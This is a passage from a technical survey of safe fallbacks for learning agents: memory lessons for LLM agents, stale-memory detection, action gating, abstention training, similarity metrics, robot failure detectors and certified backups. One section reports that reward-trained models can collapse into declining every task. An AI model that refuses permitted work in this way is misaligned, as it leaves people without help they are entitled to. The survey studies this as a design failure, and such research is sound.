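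Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, measured how often agents suffer *memory-induced degradation*, meaning that they fail with memory at a task they would solve without it. They tested an agent on household tasks, science experiments and crafting in simulated text worlds, and on customer service and everyday tasks in apps. The agent first attempted a set of training tasks without memory. Several methods then turned the records of those attempts into lessons, and the agent used the lessons on new tasks, with three trials per method.

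One of the household tasks was to look at a vase under a desk lamp. According to a stored rule, such tasks end once the object is next to the lit lamp, whether it lies on the desk or is in the agent's hand. The agent switched on the lamp beside the vase and declared the task done without picking up the vase, which the task required. An earlier run contradicted the rule. The lamp had been on for several turns with a pencil beside it, and the task ended only when the agent picked the pencil up. The rule was wrong because each record is labeled only as a success or a failure, so whoever writes the rule, here a language model, has to guess which of many actions mattered.

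Lee and colleagues collected 355 failures on tasks that the agent had solved in all three trials without memory. A language model compared each failed run with a successful one and classified the cause:

| Cause | Failures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The lesson was wrong | 70 | 20% |
| The agent applied a valid lesson outside its scope | 41 | 12% |
| The agent misread or misused a valid lesson | 45 | 13% |
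| The agent followed a sound lesson but missed a better one | 28 | 8% |
| No link to memory | 171 | 48% |

About half of the failures came from a lesson that the agent followed. Lee and colleagues caution that these labels describe the agent's stated reasoning, which may not be what caused the failure.

Lee and colleagues reran the agent without memory on the tasks that it had already solved that way in at least two of three trials. It failed 9.7% of the time, so fresh reasoning is an unreliable fallback even on tasks that the agent can usually do. Three established memory methods failed at similar or higher rates on these tasks.

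Lee and colleagues' system, WikiTrace, links every lesson to a summary of the run it came from and to the full record of that run. The prompt includes instructions to check the record when a lesson lacks detail, conflicts with another or comes from a failed run, and to check again whenever an action fails. With WikiTrace, the agent failed on 4.5% of the tasks it could usually do, compared with 6.5% with the same lessons but no links. Wrong or misapplied lessons caused 13 failures with the links and 26 without them. The average score over all tasks was 90.2 with WikiTrace, 87.0 with the lessons alone and 79.5 with no memory. Each task cost about 17% more with WikiTrace than with the lessons alone.

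The agent opened an earlier record in 22% of runs on easy tasks and 44% of runs on hard ones, and the record changed its plan in 43% of the runs where it opened one. A record also can't show whether a lesson still holds if conditions have changed since the record was made.

### Detecting a case that has gone out of date

In *Many Steps into One*, Zhou, Rong and colleagues (2026) studied memories that were right when the agent stored them but later became *stale*. Many systems judge a memory by counting votes. In ExpeL, for example, a new lesson starts with 2 points, gains one when it helps and loses one when it doesn't, and the system deletes it at 0.

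Suppose a healthy memory fails 5% of the time, and a change in the facts raises that to 25%. A failure is then 0.25/0.05 = 5 times as likely from a stale memory as from a healthy one. A success is 0.95/0.75 = 1.27 times as likely from a healthy memory as from a stale one. Evidence from separate trials multiplies, so its logarithms add, and the right weights are

- one failure: ln 5 = 1.61 towards "stale"
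- one success: ln 1.27 = 0.24 towards "healthy"

The ratio is 6.8, so one failure should count about as much as seven successes.

With equal votes, the stale memory gains an average of 0.75 points per use from its successes and loses 0.25 from its failures, so its score keeps rising on average. From a starting score of 2, the chance that it ever falls to 0 is (0.25/0.75)², or one in nine. A memory that built up points while it was healthy is even less likely to be deleted. Equal votes would be correct only if a memory's success rate fell from 95% to 5%.

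Suppose a suspicion score rises by 7 after each failure and falls by 1 after each success, but never drops below 0. For a healthy memory, which fails 5% of the time, the average change is 0.05 × 7 − 0.95 = −0.6 per use, so the score stays near 0. For the stale memory, which fails 25% of the time, the average change is 0.25 × 7 − 0.75 = +1 per use, so the score climbs. If the alarm level is set so that a healthy memory would reach it about once in 160,000 uses, this rule detects the change in 41 uses, nearly six times as fast as equal votes with the same false-alarm rate.

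The weights depend on both failure rates, so Zhou, Rong and colleagues set them separately for each memory. Each new memory also goes through a trial period, during which the agent still reasons from scratch and a verifier checks both the fresh answer and the memory's answer. The agent starts to rely on the memory only when the results show it is more useful than fresh reasoning. The test limits the chance of trusting a useless memory to a level the user chooses, such as 5%. The trial period restarts when the facts change.

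They tested this with five small open models on questions about a database whose facts they edited during the test. In one example, a memory passed its probation after 33 checked answers. An edit then cut its accuracy from 100% to 37%, and the detector flagged it four checked answers later. The agent gave 29 stale answers from this memory, compared with 2,427 under the vote counters, which still hadn't removed it when the test ended. Overall, agents using the vote counters gave 7 to 13.5 times as many stale answers as those using the new method, even when the new method received no notice of the edits.

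After a bad memory is removed, the agent goes back to reasoning from scratch, which worked poorly in this test. One model answered 37.9% of the questions correctly from scratch, and 64.8% when it could also use memories that had passed probation. Probation compares a memory with that weak alternative, so a memory that passes can still be unreliable. The memory in the example needed to be right only 49% of the time to break even.

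Caution reduced overall accuracy when changes were small. On real edits to Wikidata, a public database, a typical change affected about 3% of a memory's answers per year. The counters gave three times as many stale answers as one version of the new method, but were 3.5 points more accurate overall because they started using memories sooner. The method also needs a verifier that can tell right answers from wrong ones exactly, such as a database query or a software test, and many tasks have no such check.

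### Acting, checking or falling back

An agent's mistaken action, such as deleting a file, may be permanent, whereas an incorrect answer can often be corrected later. *SafeCommit* (Akewar and Ranjan, 2026) proposes a controller that sits between an agent and the outside world and decides whether the evidence is good enough to act on.

In their example, someone asks an agent to delete temporary files and email a colleague that the job is done. Its memory contains the folder and the address, but both entries may be out of date. The controller lists the possible situations that would affect safety:

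| Possible situation | Delete the folder | Send the email |
|---|---|---|
| Both memories are correct | Safe | Safe |
| The folder now holds shared results | Unsafe | Safe |
| The address is outdated or planted by an attacker | Safe | Unsafe |

The controller allows an action only if it is safe in every situation that remains plausible. Here it would block both the deletion and the email. It then looks for a low-risk check, called a *probe*, that could rule out a situation blocking either action. Looking up who owns the folder could unblock the deletion, and checking a directory could unblock the email. If no probe is worth running, the controller falls back to waiting for more evidence, asking a person or doing nothing.

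To decide what counts as plausible, the controller scores each situation on matters such as the age and source of the evidence. It sets the cut-off using past cases in which the truth is known, so that the true situation stays on the list with probability at least 1 − α. An allowed action can be unsafe only if the true situation is missing, so the chance of an unsafe action is at most α. If there is also a chance β that nobody thought of the true situation in the first place, the limit becomes

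β + (1 − β)α

With α at 0.05 and β at 0.10, this is 0.145. Better calibration can reduce α, but it can't add a situation that the controller never considered.

Akewar and Ranjan tested the controller in a simulator, with α at 0.05:

| Method | Unsafe actions | Tasks completed | Fallbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act on the most plausible situation | 41.2% | 58.8% | 0% |
| Make one random check, then act | 4.8% | 95.2% | 0% |
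| SafeCommit without probes | 2.5% | 44.7% | 52.8% |
| SafeCommit with up to two probes | 2.6% | 97.4% | 0% |

Without probes, the controller was safe mainly because it refused to act in more than half the cases. Probes let it finish almost every task at about the same risk. But a single random probe also removed most of the risk, so choosing the probe carefully helped only a little in this test. When the list of possible situations omitted the true one about 10% of the time, unsafe actions rose to 10.1%.

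The simulator contained no language model. Akewar and Ranjan specified by hand which actions were safe in each situation, and every probe returned a correct result. The guarantee also covers only one decision. If an agent made 20 independent decisions, each with the full 5% risk, the chance of at least one unsafe action would be 64%.

SafeCommit's fallback is to wait or ask a person, which is more cautious than MemRL's fallback because neither action changes anything in the outside world. This works for an agent that deletes files, but not for one that has to keep a helicopter in the air.

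### Training a model to choose the fallback

A model can also be trained to decide for itself when to fall back, without a separate controller. Ordinary reinforcement learning discourages falling back, because if only success earns a reward, a wild guess is always worth at least as much as giving up. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) began with the obvious correction, a reward of 1 for success, c for a fallback and 0 for an error, with c between 0 and 1. An agent that maximises this reward should attempt a task whenever its chance of success is above c.

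They first tried it on a small neural network in a maze. The network could look for the goal, which took up to 50 steps, or walk down an open passage to a safe square. With a standard learning algorithm, the result depended heavily on c:

- At 0.1, the network almost never used the fallback.
- At 0.2, it kept some success but soon stopped improving.
- At 0.3 and every higher value they tried, it always used the fallback and never attempted the maze.

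The collapse begins because an untrained agent is bad at the task. If its attempts succeed 20% of the time and c is 0.3, falling back earns more, so the agent learns to fall back before it has learned to solve mazes. It then has trouble unlearning this. Arora and colleagues proved that the learning signal shrinks in proportion to the probability of the remaining outcomes. Once the agent falls back 99.9% of the time, it hardly ever sees a success to learn from. Language models had the same difficulty. One that trained on mathematics with c at 0.4 ended up declining every problem.

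Their solution, GracefulRL, maximises a different quantity for each task:

(1 − c) × ln P(success) + c × ln(1 − P(error))

Because of the logarithm, raising the chance of success from 0.001 to 0.002 changes the first term as much as raising it from 0.1 to 0.2. The signal therefore stays strong even when success is rare.

The new objective also changes the best policy. Suppose attempts at a task succeed with a fixed probability p less than c. The original reward is highest if the agent always falls back, while the new objective is highest if it attempts the task a fraction (1 − c)/(1 − p) of the time. With c at 0.8 and p at 0.1, the agent attempts the task 22% of the time and makes an error in 20% of all tries, including those where it falls back. The new objective therefore prevents the collapse but also rewards some attempts that will probably fail.

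On problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, the most cautious setting cut a model's error rate from 79.1% to 8.9%, while its success rate fell by only 3.1 percentage points. The model declined more than 70% of the problems, most of which it would otherwise have got wrong. In the game Minesweeper, where the fallback was to reach the end without hitting a mine, a fallback reward of 0.5 reduced errors from 17.0% to 6.0% and raised success from 67.4% to 77.4%. Arora and colleagues suspect that playing safely keeps the agent in positions from which it can still win. With the same reward, the standard algorithm always fell back.

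The researchers built a harmless fallback into all three tests. The passage to the safe square was always open, and a model could always write that it didn't know the answer. The researchers did not test agents that edit software or work on long tasks. For those agents, the fallback might be to undo a series of changes or hand the job to another model, and either can also go wrong.

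## How the similarity measure decides what counts as known

A fallback protects an agent only if the agent notices that it needs one. In the cases so far, that depends on a similarity measure and a cut-off, and the cut-offs come from very different places:

| Method | What it compares | When stored experience applies | Where the cut-off comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| PI-SRL | States | Nearest case is closer than θ | Average change in state per step of the baseline |
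| PR-SRL | States | With a probability that falls as the distance grows | The same rule, plus a steepness k found by trial |
| SPIBB's helicopter test | States where the baseline took the same action | Pseudo-count reaches m | Trial flights in a simulator |
| GoSafeOpt | States from earlier safe runs | Stored clearance exceeds what the robot could lose | A Lipschitz constant |
| Asking a mentor | States where the mentor took the same action | Nearest case is within θ | Length of the task and number of dimensions |
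| MemRL | Task descriptions | Similarity exceeds δ | A choice for each benchmark |

Only GoSafeOpt's cut-off depends on how close a stored run came to an accident. The other methods use distance alone, so the choice of distance measure matters a great deal.

### Metres, radians and degrees

Suppose a car's state is its position in metres and its heading in radians, and the threshold θ is 0.5. A state that differs from a stored case only by 0.3 radians of heading is 0.3 away, so it counts as known. If heading is measured in degrees, the same state is about 17 away and counts as unknown.

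PI-SRL's rule for choosing θ doesn't remove this problem, because it adjusts when all the variables are rescaled equally but not when only one is. Suppose the car moves half a metre and turns 5 degrees on every step. With the heading in radians, the rule gives a θ of about 0.51, so a state can differ from a stored case by half a metre or by 29 degrees and still count as known. With the heading in degrees, θ is about 5.0, so the state can differ by 5 metres, which is more than the car's length, but by only 5 degrees.

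PI-SRL's threshold θ of 0.01 for the parking task makes sense only if García and Fernández rescaled the car's state. But they don't mention rescaling where they define the distance and give θ for each task, so a reader can't tell how many metres they treated as equal to one radian. They did rescale the helicopter's state for a chart, in which a value above 1 on any variable meant a crash. Measuring distance on that scale would have given θ a clear meaning, since a difference of 0.1 would be a tenth of the way from the target to a crash.

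They also acknowledge that Euclidean distance doesn't suit many problems, and say they chose only tasks where it had already worked, so their good results are little evidence that it would work on other tasks.

### False matches and missed matches

A similarity measure can fail in two ways. In a *false match*, the agent treats a state as known although the stored action is unsafe there. In a *missed match*, the agent falls back on the baseline policy although the stored action would have worked. If the baseline is safe, false matches are more dangerous.

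Suppose the stored action would work in four states, at distances of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 from the nearest case, and would cause a crash in three others, at 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8. The threshold then decides which mistakes the agent makes:

| θ | False matches | Missed matches |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.45 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.70 | 2 | 0 |

No threshold avoids both errors, because the safe and dangerous states overlap in distance. Only a better measure can separate them. A common score for how well a measure does this is the *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen dangerous state is further from the stored cases than a randomly chosen safe one. It ranges from 0.5 for a useless measure to 1 for a perfect one. Here the dangerous state is further away in 9 of the 12 possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75.

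When García and Fernández counted needless and missed calls for PR-SRL, they treated the threshold θ as a perfect classifier, so a dangerous state within θ of a stored case never counted as a mistake.

### Walls, irrelevant variables and too many dimensions

Even with sensible units, straight-line distance ignores walls. Two parallel corridors might be separated by a thin wall, with a charging station for robots at the end of one and an open stairwell at the end of the other. Two robots on either side of the wall may be only 20 centimetres apart, but driving forward is right for one and would send the other down the stairwell. Giving more weight to sideways distance would separate them, but it would also separate neighbouring positions within each corridor that are safe to treat as similar. Counting the steps needed to travel from one state to the other would tell the corridors apart, but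 it would not mark the edge of the stairwell as dangerous, since a robot can cross that edge in a single step.

Irrelevant variables cause both kinds of mistake. Suppose a robot's state includes its battery temperature, which doesn't affect how it should drive. A stored case that differs by 0.1 in the relevant variables and by 0.6 in temperature is 0.61 away, so with θ at 0.5 the agent misses a good match. If another case has the same temperature but differs by 0.4 in the relevant variables, the agent retrieves that case instead, and the action stored in it may be wrong.

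Having many variables also makes the distances to the nearest and furthest cases more alike. If 1,000 cases are scattered at random in a two-dimensional space one unit wide in each dimension, the furthest case from a new state is usually dozens of times as far away as the nearest. In 1,000 dimensions, the nearest is about 12.2 away and the furthest about 13.6, so a small change in θ can turn nearly every state from unknown to known. This problem is separate from the number of cases needed to cover the space, which made the mentor's guarantees so weak in twelve dimensions. But real states are rarely scattered at random. A helicopter's tilt and sideways speed tend to change together, for example, so its states occupy far less of the space than its twelve variables allow.

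### Weights from data

One remedy is to weight each variable by how much it normally varies. The *Mahalanobis distance* does this. If the variables vary independently, it is

d = √[((x₁ − μ₁)/σ₁)² + ((x₂ − μ₂)/σ₂)² + …]

where μ is a variable's average in the familiar data and σ its standard deviation. If a car's heading normally varies by 0.05 radians, a deviation of 0.1 counts as 2. In degrees, both figures are 57 times as large and the answer is still 2.

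*Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026) describes a version of this for humanoid robots in shops. It groups the demonstrations into clusters and measures how far the current situation is from the nearest cluster, allowing for that cluster's spread. The thresholds for "familiar", "somewhat unfamiliar" and "very unfamiliar" come from distances within the training data, so the method needs no examples of failure. But the spread reflects only what the demonstrator happened to do. If the demonstrator always held a cup at the same height, the method flags a harmless change in height as unfamiliar.

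Another approach is to learn the weights from the effects of actions. Taylor, Kulis and Sha (2011), in *Metric Learning for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, give the example of a robot with a laser that reads distances in metres and a sonar that reads them in feet. In a squared Euclidean distance, the same gap counts nearly 11 times as much on the sonar. Their algorithm, HOLLER, works as follows:

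1. The agent acts at random for one or more episodes and records how each action changed the state.
2. It takes three changes that the same action caused at around the same time, and works out which two are most alike in direction and size.
3. It adjusts the weights so that these two are closer together than the less similar pair.

They tested it on *mountain car*, in which a car with a weak engine has to get up a hill. Each step costs one point, and an episode ends after 500 steps if the car hasn't reached the top. The agent predicts the effect of an action from similar states, so it depends on a good distance. The table gives the average reward per episode at the end of training:

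| Task | Euclidean distance | Weights from 1 episode | Weights from 10 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | −126 | −118 | −117 |
| Velocity readings scaled too small | −268 | −227 | −199 |
| Random third variable added | −164 | −128 | −124 |

The difference on the standard task may be due to chance. On the other two tasks, the learned weights removed much of the damage, although the gain from a single episode with bad scaling wasn't statistically significant. The test with a random variable added only one such variable, so it gives little evidence about states with dozens of them.

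The random episodes are harmless in mountain car, where the worst outcome is 500 wasted steps, but they would crash a helicopter. HOLLER could learn from the baseline's flights instead, but it would then learn only how the helicopter responds to the baseline's usual actions near the baseline's usual paths. Taylor and colleagues also assume that the same action has similar effects at nearby times, and note that this assumption fails when an agent hits a wall. The weights may therefore be least reliable where a false match would do the most harm.

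### Comparing consequences

*Bisimulation metrics* compare what happens in two states after each action, not what the sensors read. Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2012), in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, propose them for tasks with a finite number of states and suggest using them to improve nearest-neighbour methods. In a common form, the distance between states s and t is

d(s, t) = maxₐ [ |r(s, a) − r(t, a)| + γ × W(s, t, a) ]

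The first term is the difference in expected reward if the agent takes action a in both states. W is the average distance between the next states, measured by d itself. If the outcomes are random, W pairs the possible next states to make this average as small as possible. The distance between s and t is the largest result over all actions.

In the two corridors, the robot earns 10 points for reaching the charging station and loses 10 for falling down the stairs. Either event ends the episode, other moves earn nothing, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The robot can drive forward or stop for good, and stopping earns 0 everywhere.

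- One step from the end of each corridor, driving forward earns −10 in one and 10 in the other, so the two states are 20 apart.
- Two steps from the end, driving forward earns nothing in either corridor but leads to states that are 20 apart, so the distance is 0.9 × 20 = 18.
- Three steps from the end, it is 0.9 × 18 = 16.2.

The states remain far apart no matter how thin the wall is. Equivalent positions in two corridors that both lead to charging stations have a distance of 0 between them, even if the corridors are in different buildings. A variable that affects neither rewards nor movement, such as the battery temperature, has no effect on the distance. Ferns and colleagues also prove that their distances limit how much the best achievable values of two states can differ. In the form given here, this difference is at most d.

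Comanici and Precup (2011), in *Basis Function Discovery Using Spectral Clustering and Bisimulation Metrics*, found that value estimates improved when they grouped states by such a metric instead of by which states lie next to each other. But to calculate the distance, the agent has to know the rewards and next states for *every* action, including driving into the stairwell. The 20 in the example includes the −10 for falling, which an agent without a simulator or a designer's warning can learn only by falling. The metric can also be too strict, because it may separate two states based on an action that no sensible agent would take. The mentor theory's local generalization assumption avoids this by comparing only the mentor's actions.

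The methods that can learn a distance before anything goes wrong therefore capture what is usual or how the system moves, while the method that captures danger requires prior information about the danger.

### Nearest neighbours in camera images

When a robot acts from camera images, researchers usually compare *features*, the numbers that a trained neural network computes from an image, because the robot can't rely on hand-set weights for each pixel. Many recent tests use vision-language-action models, networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements.

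Grachev, LaRocque and Moured (2026) built a robot policy that works entirely by retrieval in *How Much of Your VLA is kNN*. Its memory holds about 137,000 moments from 1,693 demonstrations of simulated tasks with a robot arm. For each new moment, the policy finds the 13 most similar ones, at most one per demonstration, and blends the movements that followed them. It measures similarity by a distance with separate terms for the images, the robot's joints, the instruction, the time and recent history. It divides each term by its typical size so no term dominates because of its units.

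The policy succeeded in 91.7% of runs, a higher rate than some of the trained models in the comparison. Using raw pixels instead of features reduced success to 57.2%. Ignoring the instruction lowered success by 27 percentage points, while leaving out the robot's joint data made no clear difference. Despite their many dimensions, the features evidently preserve enough contrast between cases for retrieval to work.

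The choice of features can also make the method fail. A simpler version of the policy succeeded in 86.9% of runs with features from the model π₀, but in only 17.9% after π₀ was trained further on the same tasks. The features had collapsed into one cluster per task, so the nearest neighbours still came from the right task but often from the wrong moment in it.

Grachev and colleagues propose a check that needs only demonstrations. For each of a set of held-out moments, they compare the movements of its nearest neighbours with those of all stored moments from the same task:

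LAC = 1 − (average squared difference from the neighbours' movements) / (average squared difference from all movements in the task)

If the neighbours differ by 0.2 and the task as a whole by 1, the score is 0.8. The collapsed features scored 0.55 and all the others between 0.76 and 0.88. The score tests PI-SRL's assumption that nearby states have similar actions, and a designer could compute it before the agent takes any risks. Because it is an average, it could hide a few places where the assumption fails badly. It also didn't reliably rank features of similar quality.

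The retrieval policy always acts on its neighbours, however distant they are. *DistAL* (O'Mahoney and Havoutis, 2026) tested whether that distance predicts failure. It measured how far each camera image lay from the ten nearest images in the robot's training data and averaged this distance over each run. Across two simulated benchmarks and two real tasks, the mean AUROC was 0.82 with features from the model's vision network, but only 0.57 with features from the output of its language model. On one benchmark, the language model features scored 0.31, so failed runs tended to be closer to the training data than successful ones.

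A fallback has to act on single moments, and the better features scored only 0.67 on those. On a real task with a pen lid they scored 0.56, close to chance. The robot gripped the lid correctly but then let it slip, which was hard to see in the images. As with the wind in the helicopter task, the cause of the failure was largely missing from what the agent compared. O'Mahoney and Havoutis also point out that a robot could stay in familiar positions and never finish its task, and that a good recovery may pass through unfamiliar ones.

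Studies disagree on which distance measure is best. The Mahalanobis distance did worse than nearest neighbours in one set of tests, scoring 0.71, but *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) reports that it was the most stable of the alternatives tested.

*SAFE* (2025) argues that a general-purpose robot will often meet new tasks, and that treating every one as a failure is too restrictive. In its simulated tests, a nearest-neighbour detector averaged 0.81 on the tasks used to build it and 0.74 on others. The paper's own detector, a small network trained on both successful and failed runs, reached up to 0.78 on the new tasks. In one model, failures from different tasks produced similar features, so failures in a cheap or simulated task might help predict expensive ones.

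Stored failures can improve simple distance measures too. The detectors in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) give a state a high score if it is both far from successful examples and close to failed ones. PI-SRL can't do this because it discards its crashes. But this approach requires collecting failures, which the fallback is meant to prevent.

False alarms are also common. *PREFAIL* (2026) reports that detectors of unfamiliar states tend to predict failure too early in a run. It describes FIPER, which raises an alarm only if the state looks unfamiliar and the robot's planned actions are unusually uncertain. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025), which introduced FIPER, reports that the system's detector of unfamiliar states learns from just a few successful runs. Requiring both signals reduces missed matches but lets through any false match that only one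 of them would have caught.

### Rewind-IL returns to a stored checkpoint

*Rewind-IL* (Zheng, Seenivasan and colleagues, 2026) uses similarity to decide where a robot should go after a failure, but it detects the failure with a different signal. The robot plans a short sequence of movements at every step, so successive plans overlap. The detector, TIDE, is the average squared difference between the new plan and the previous one over the steps they share. If the robot planned to move its gripper by 2 and then 3 centimetres, and now plans 2 and 5 for the same two steps, TIDE is (0² + 2²)/2 = 2. A sudden rise suggests something unexpected has happened. The alarm threshold comes from ten successful runs, and TIDE exceeds it at no more than about one in 1,000 moments in those runs.

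The system prepares for recovery before the robot starts work:

1. A vision-language model watches videos of the demonstrations and marks safe intermediate points, such as the moment just after the robot has grasped an object.
2. The robot's own network computes features for these moments.
3. For each point in the task, the system stores the features of the most typical demonstration as a checkpoint.

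During a run, the system compares the robot's current features with every checkpoint by *cosine similarity*, which depends on the direction of two lists of numbers, not their size. When similarity to the closest checkpoint has not reached a new peak for 30 steps, about a second, the system treats that checkpoint as passed. After an alarm, the robot returns to the joint positions it had at that peak, deletes its old plan and tries again.

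Zheng and colleagues tested this on a real two-armed robot, using six tasks, such as putting a hammer in a drawer, and 20 runs per condition. In the disturbed runs, a person interfered until part of the task visibly failed.

| System | Success, undisturbed | Success, disturbed |
|---|---|---|
| Robot alone | 66.7% | 18.3% |
| Rewind-IL | 80.0% | 76.7% |
| Rival detector, same checkpoints | 74.2% | 67.5% |
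| TIDE, but the robot backs up only until the alarm stops | 66.7% | 20.8% |

The last row shows that detecting a failure was almost useless unless the robot had a good place to return to. Backing up until the alarm stopped left it on the path that had led to the failure.

TIDE detected 92% of failed runs and raised a false alarm in 2% of successful ones. A detector based on Mahalanobis distance caught 81% of failed runs but raised false alarms in 65% of successful ones. Part of this gap may come from the cut-off. All the detectors used the same strict cut-off, and Zheng and colleagues report results at other cut-offs only for TIDE. At the loosest of these, the average of TIDE's accuracy on failed runs and on successful runs fell from 0.95 to 0.51, which is no better than chance.

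TIDE caught only half the failures in folding a towel, where successive plans vary even when nothing is wrong. Failures are also hard for TIDE to detect when a robot confidently follows a wrong plan, because its successive plans still agree with each other.

The system picks the most similar checkpoint without a distance threshold, so it can pick one that is a poor match. Returning to a checkpoint restores the robot's joint positions but not the positions of the objects around it, and Zheng and colleagues leave checking the scene before a return for future work. In their tests, the robot moved back in a direct path because the space was clear. For crowded spaces, they suggest retracing the robot's recent movements or using a motion planner.

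## Where a safe baseline comes from, and when there is none

Recognising an unfamiliar state helps only if the agent then has something better to do. All the methods so far fall back on something, but the grounds for trusting it vary a great deal:

| Method | Fallback | Grounds for trusting it |
|---|---|---|
| PI-SRL and PR-SRL | One existing controller | It did not crash in simulation |
| SPIBB | The policy that produced the log | Its average return in past use |
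| GoSafeOpt | A setting from an earlier safe run | A proof, if the user's limits on the robot's behaviour are right |
| Asking a mentor | A person or an expert policy | None: the proof promises only to do about as well as the mentor |
| MemRL | The language model without its memory | None |
| SafeCommit | Waiting or asking a person | Neither changes anything in the outside world |

### Three strengths of "safe"

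A clean test record, such as that of the helicopter baseline in PI-SRL, is the weakest evidence of safety because testing can miss failures that are rare or occur only in untested conditions.

Years of service provide much more evidence about a controller, including how it handles storms and broken sensors that nobody thought to simulate. But this evidence mostly covers states that the controller's own actions led to. A learning agent may hand over in a state that the old controller would never have reached, and an accident-free record shows little about whether the controller can recover from such a state.

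A proof can show that a controller avoids every error state if it starts anywhere in a stated set, including states that nobody has tried. In theory this is the strongest kind of safety, but it depends on a model of the system. If a proof that a car can stop in time assumes dry asphalt, it does not apply on ice, and a long service record that includes winters may then be better evidence.

### A sound baseline called too late

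Whether a state is recoverable depends on the baseline as well as the state. Suppose a car's baseline is to brake as hard as it can. At speed v and deceleration a, the car stops within a distance of

v² / (2a)

At 20 metres per second (72 km/h), that is 25 metres on a dry road, where a is 8 metres per second squared, and 50 metres on a wet road, where a is 4. The table shows what happens if the baseline takes over at different distances from an obstacle:

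| Distance to obstacle | Dry road | Wet road |
|---|---|---|
| 60 m | Stops 35 m short | Stops 10 m short |
| 30 m | Stops 5 m short | Hits it at 12.6 m/s |
| 20 m | Hits it at 8.9 m/s | Hits it at 15.5 m/s |

The brakes work perfectly in every case. The crashes happen because the agent called the baseline in a state that was no longer recoverable. If the handover takes half a second, the car travels another 10 metres before braking, so it needs 35 metres to stop even on a dry road.

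Distance from a stored case is a poor guide to this boundary. At 30 metres from the obstacle, the car can stop from 20 metres per second but not from 22, which would take 30.25 metres. These two states are so close that neither PI-SRL nor PR-SRL would reliably distinguish them, whereas GoSafeOpt checks its backup's remaining clearance.

### Controllers written by hand

For many tasks, a poor but reliable controller is easy to write. *An Agency-Transferring Model-Free Policy Enhancement Technique* (Bolychev, Malaniya and colleagues, 2026) includes a task in which a robot earns a bonus for catching a moving treasure on its way to a goal. The baseline controller ignores the treasure and turns the robot towards the goal in proportion to its heading error. It takes a few lines of code, and with this controller the robot reached the goal in every episode.

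The software for the 2009 helicopter competition also came with a baseline controller. García and Fernández report that two rival research groups started their own learning methods from it. One group added more controllers, but needed a special round of training before the competition to get them.

The F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system, which entered service with the US Air Force in 2014, is a hand-written fallback that takes control from a human pilot. It rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up hard. The system continually predicts the path of this recovery, compares it with a stored terrain map, and takes over only when the path comes too close to the ground. The trigger therefore depends on whether the aircraft can still recover, not on whether its state is unfamiliar. Engineers could write this baseline because the same manoeuvre works over almost any terrain and they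 had a good model of how the aircraft climbs.

A hand-written controller may be safe in only one respect. Bolychev and colleagues also tested an underwater vehicle that has to reach an opening at the surface while avoiding a contaminated zone. The baseline always reached the opening, but it steered straight through the zone, on average going more than 50 times as deep into it as the policies that later learned from the baseline. It counts as a safe baseline only if the error states don't include contamination.

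### Policies already in service

An organisation that wants to improve an existing process can use that process as its baseline. Bolychev and colleagues give the examples of a delivery company's routing rules and a trader's crude but profitable strategy. SPIBB relies on this kind of baseline.

In 2018, Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind described an industrial example, a system that directly controlled the cooling in Google's data centres. Every five minutes, it used thousands of sensor readings to choose new settings, which the local control system checked against the operators' limits. Operators could leave AI control at any time, and the plant would return to its ordinary rules, which were available because they had run the cooling before the AI did. Large buildings also warm up slowly, which presumably leaves more time for a handover than there is in a helicopter.

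### People as the fallback

A person serving as the baseline can handle situations that no programmer foresaw, but a learning agent may need help too often for a person to provide it. In the helicopter task, PI-SRL called its baseline on about one step in nine. At ten decisions per second, a person would have to respond more than once per second, and the 5,000 episodes of one experiment would take over 800 hours.

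If a system rarely calls on a human expert, the expert may not be ready when it does, especially after hours of not having to act. In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car with a human safety operator killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the operator had been looking at her phone.

The United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping, Regulation 157, requires an automatic fallback in case the human one fails. The car first asks the driver to take over. If the driver doesn't respond, it performs a *minimum risk manoeuvre*, which normally means slowing by no more than 4 metres per second squared until it stops. At that rate, stopping from 60 km/h, the top speed in the regulation's first version, takes about 35 metres. The manoeuvre is available because it needs little more than the steering and braking that the car already uses to keep its lane.

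### A backup with a proof

In 1998, Seto, Krogh, Sha and Chutinan proposed the *Simplex architecture* so that engineers could try out a new controller on a running system. As *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (Malaniya, Bolychev and Osinenko, 2026) summarises it, an unverified controller operates the system until a monitor predicts a loss of safety, and then a certified backup takes over.

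For the braking car, the monitor must determine whether the car could still stop if the new controller took the worst possible action until the next check. Suppose the car is travelling at 20 metres per second on a dry road and can accelerate at up to 3 metres per second squared, and the monitor checks ten times a second. By the next check, the car could have covered 2.0 metres and reached 20.3 metres per second, from which it needs 25.8 metres to stop. The new controller may stay in control only if the obstacle is at least 27.8 metres away. This works however bad the new controller is, because the calculation allows for its worst action.

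Lui Sha later cited the Boeing 777 as an example of the same principle. The 777 had a sophisticated normal flight controller and a backup that used simpler control laws from the Boeing 747. Much of the evidence for that backup came from the 747's decades of service, so a real system may follow the logic of Simplex with a baseline that engineers trust for reasons other than a proof.

The main drawback is that the learner can't leave the region in which the backup is sure to work. If the engineers can prove safety only for a small region, the monitor will interrupt many harmless actions. They also need a model of the system, which PI-SRL was designed to do without.

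### Switching on predicted reward

More recent methods, called *policy wrappers*, need neither a model nor stored cases. A wrapper combines a finished learned policy that seeks high reward with a finished fallback policy that reliably reaches a goal, such as keeping a pole upright. *A universal policy wrapper with guarantees* (Bolychev, Malaniya and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method, and Malaniya and colleagues extended it in November 2026.

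The wrapper uses the learned policy's *critic*, a neural network that estimates the value of each state. It also keeps a benchmark, which starts at the critic's value for the first state. At every step, the 2026 version applies these rules in order:

1. If the system is already in the goal region, the fallback acts.
2. If the critic's value exceeds the benchmark by at least ν, the learned policy acts, and this value becomes the new benchmark.
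3. Otherwise, the learned policy still acts with probability pλᵗ, where t is the number of steps so far. Since λ is below 1, this probability shrinks over time.
4. If none of these rules has chosen a policy, the fallback acts.

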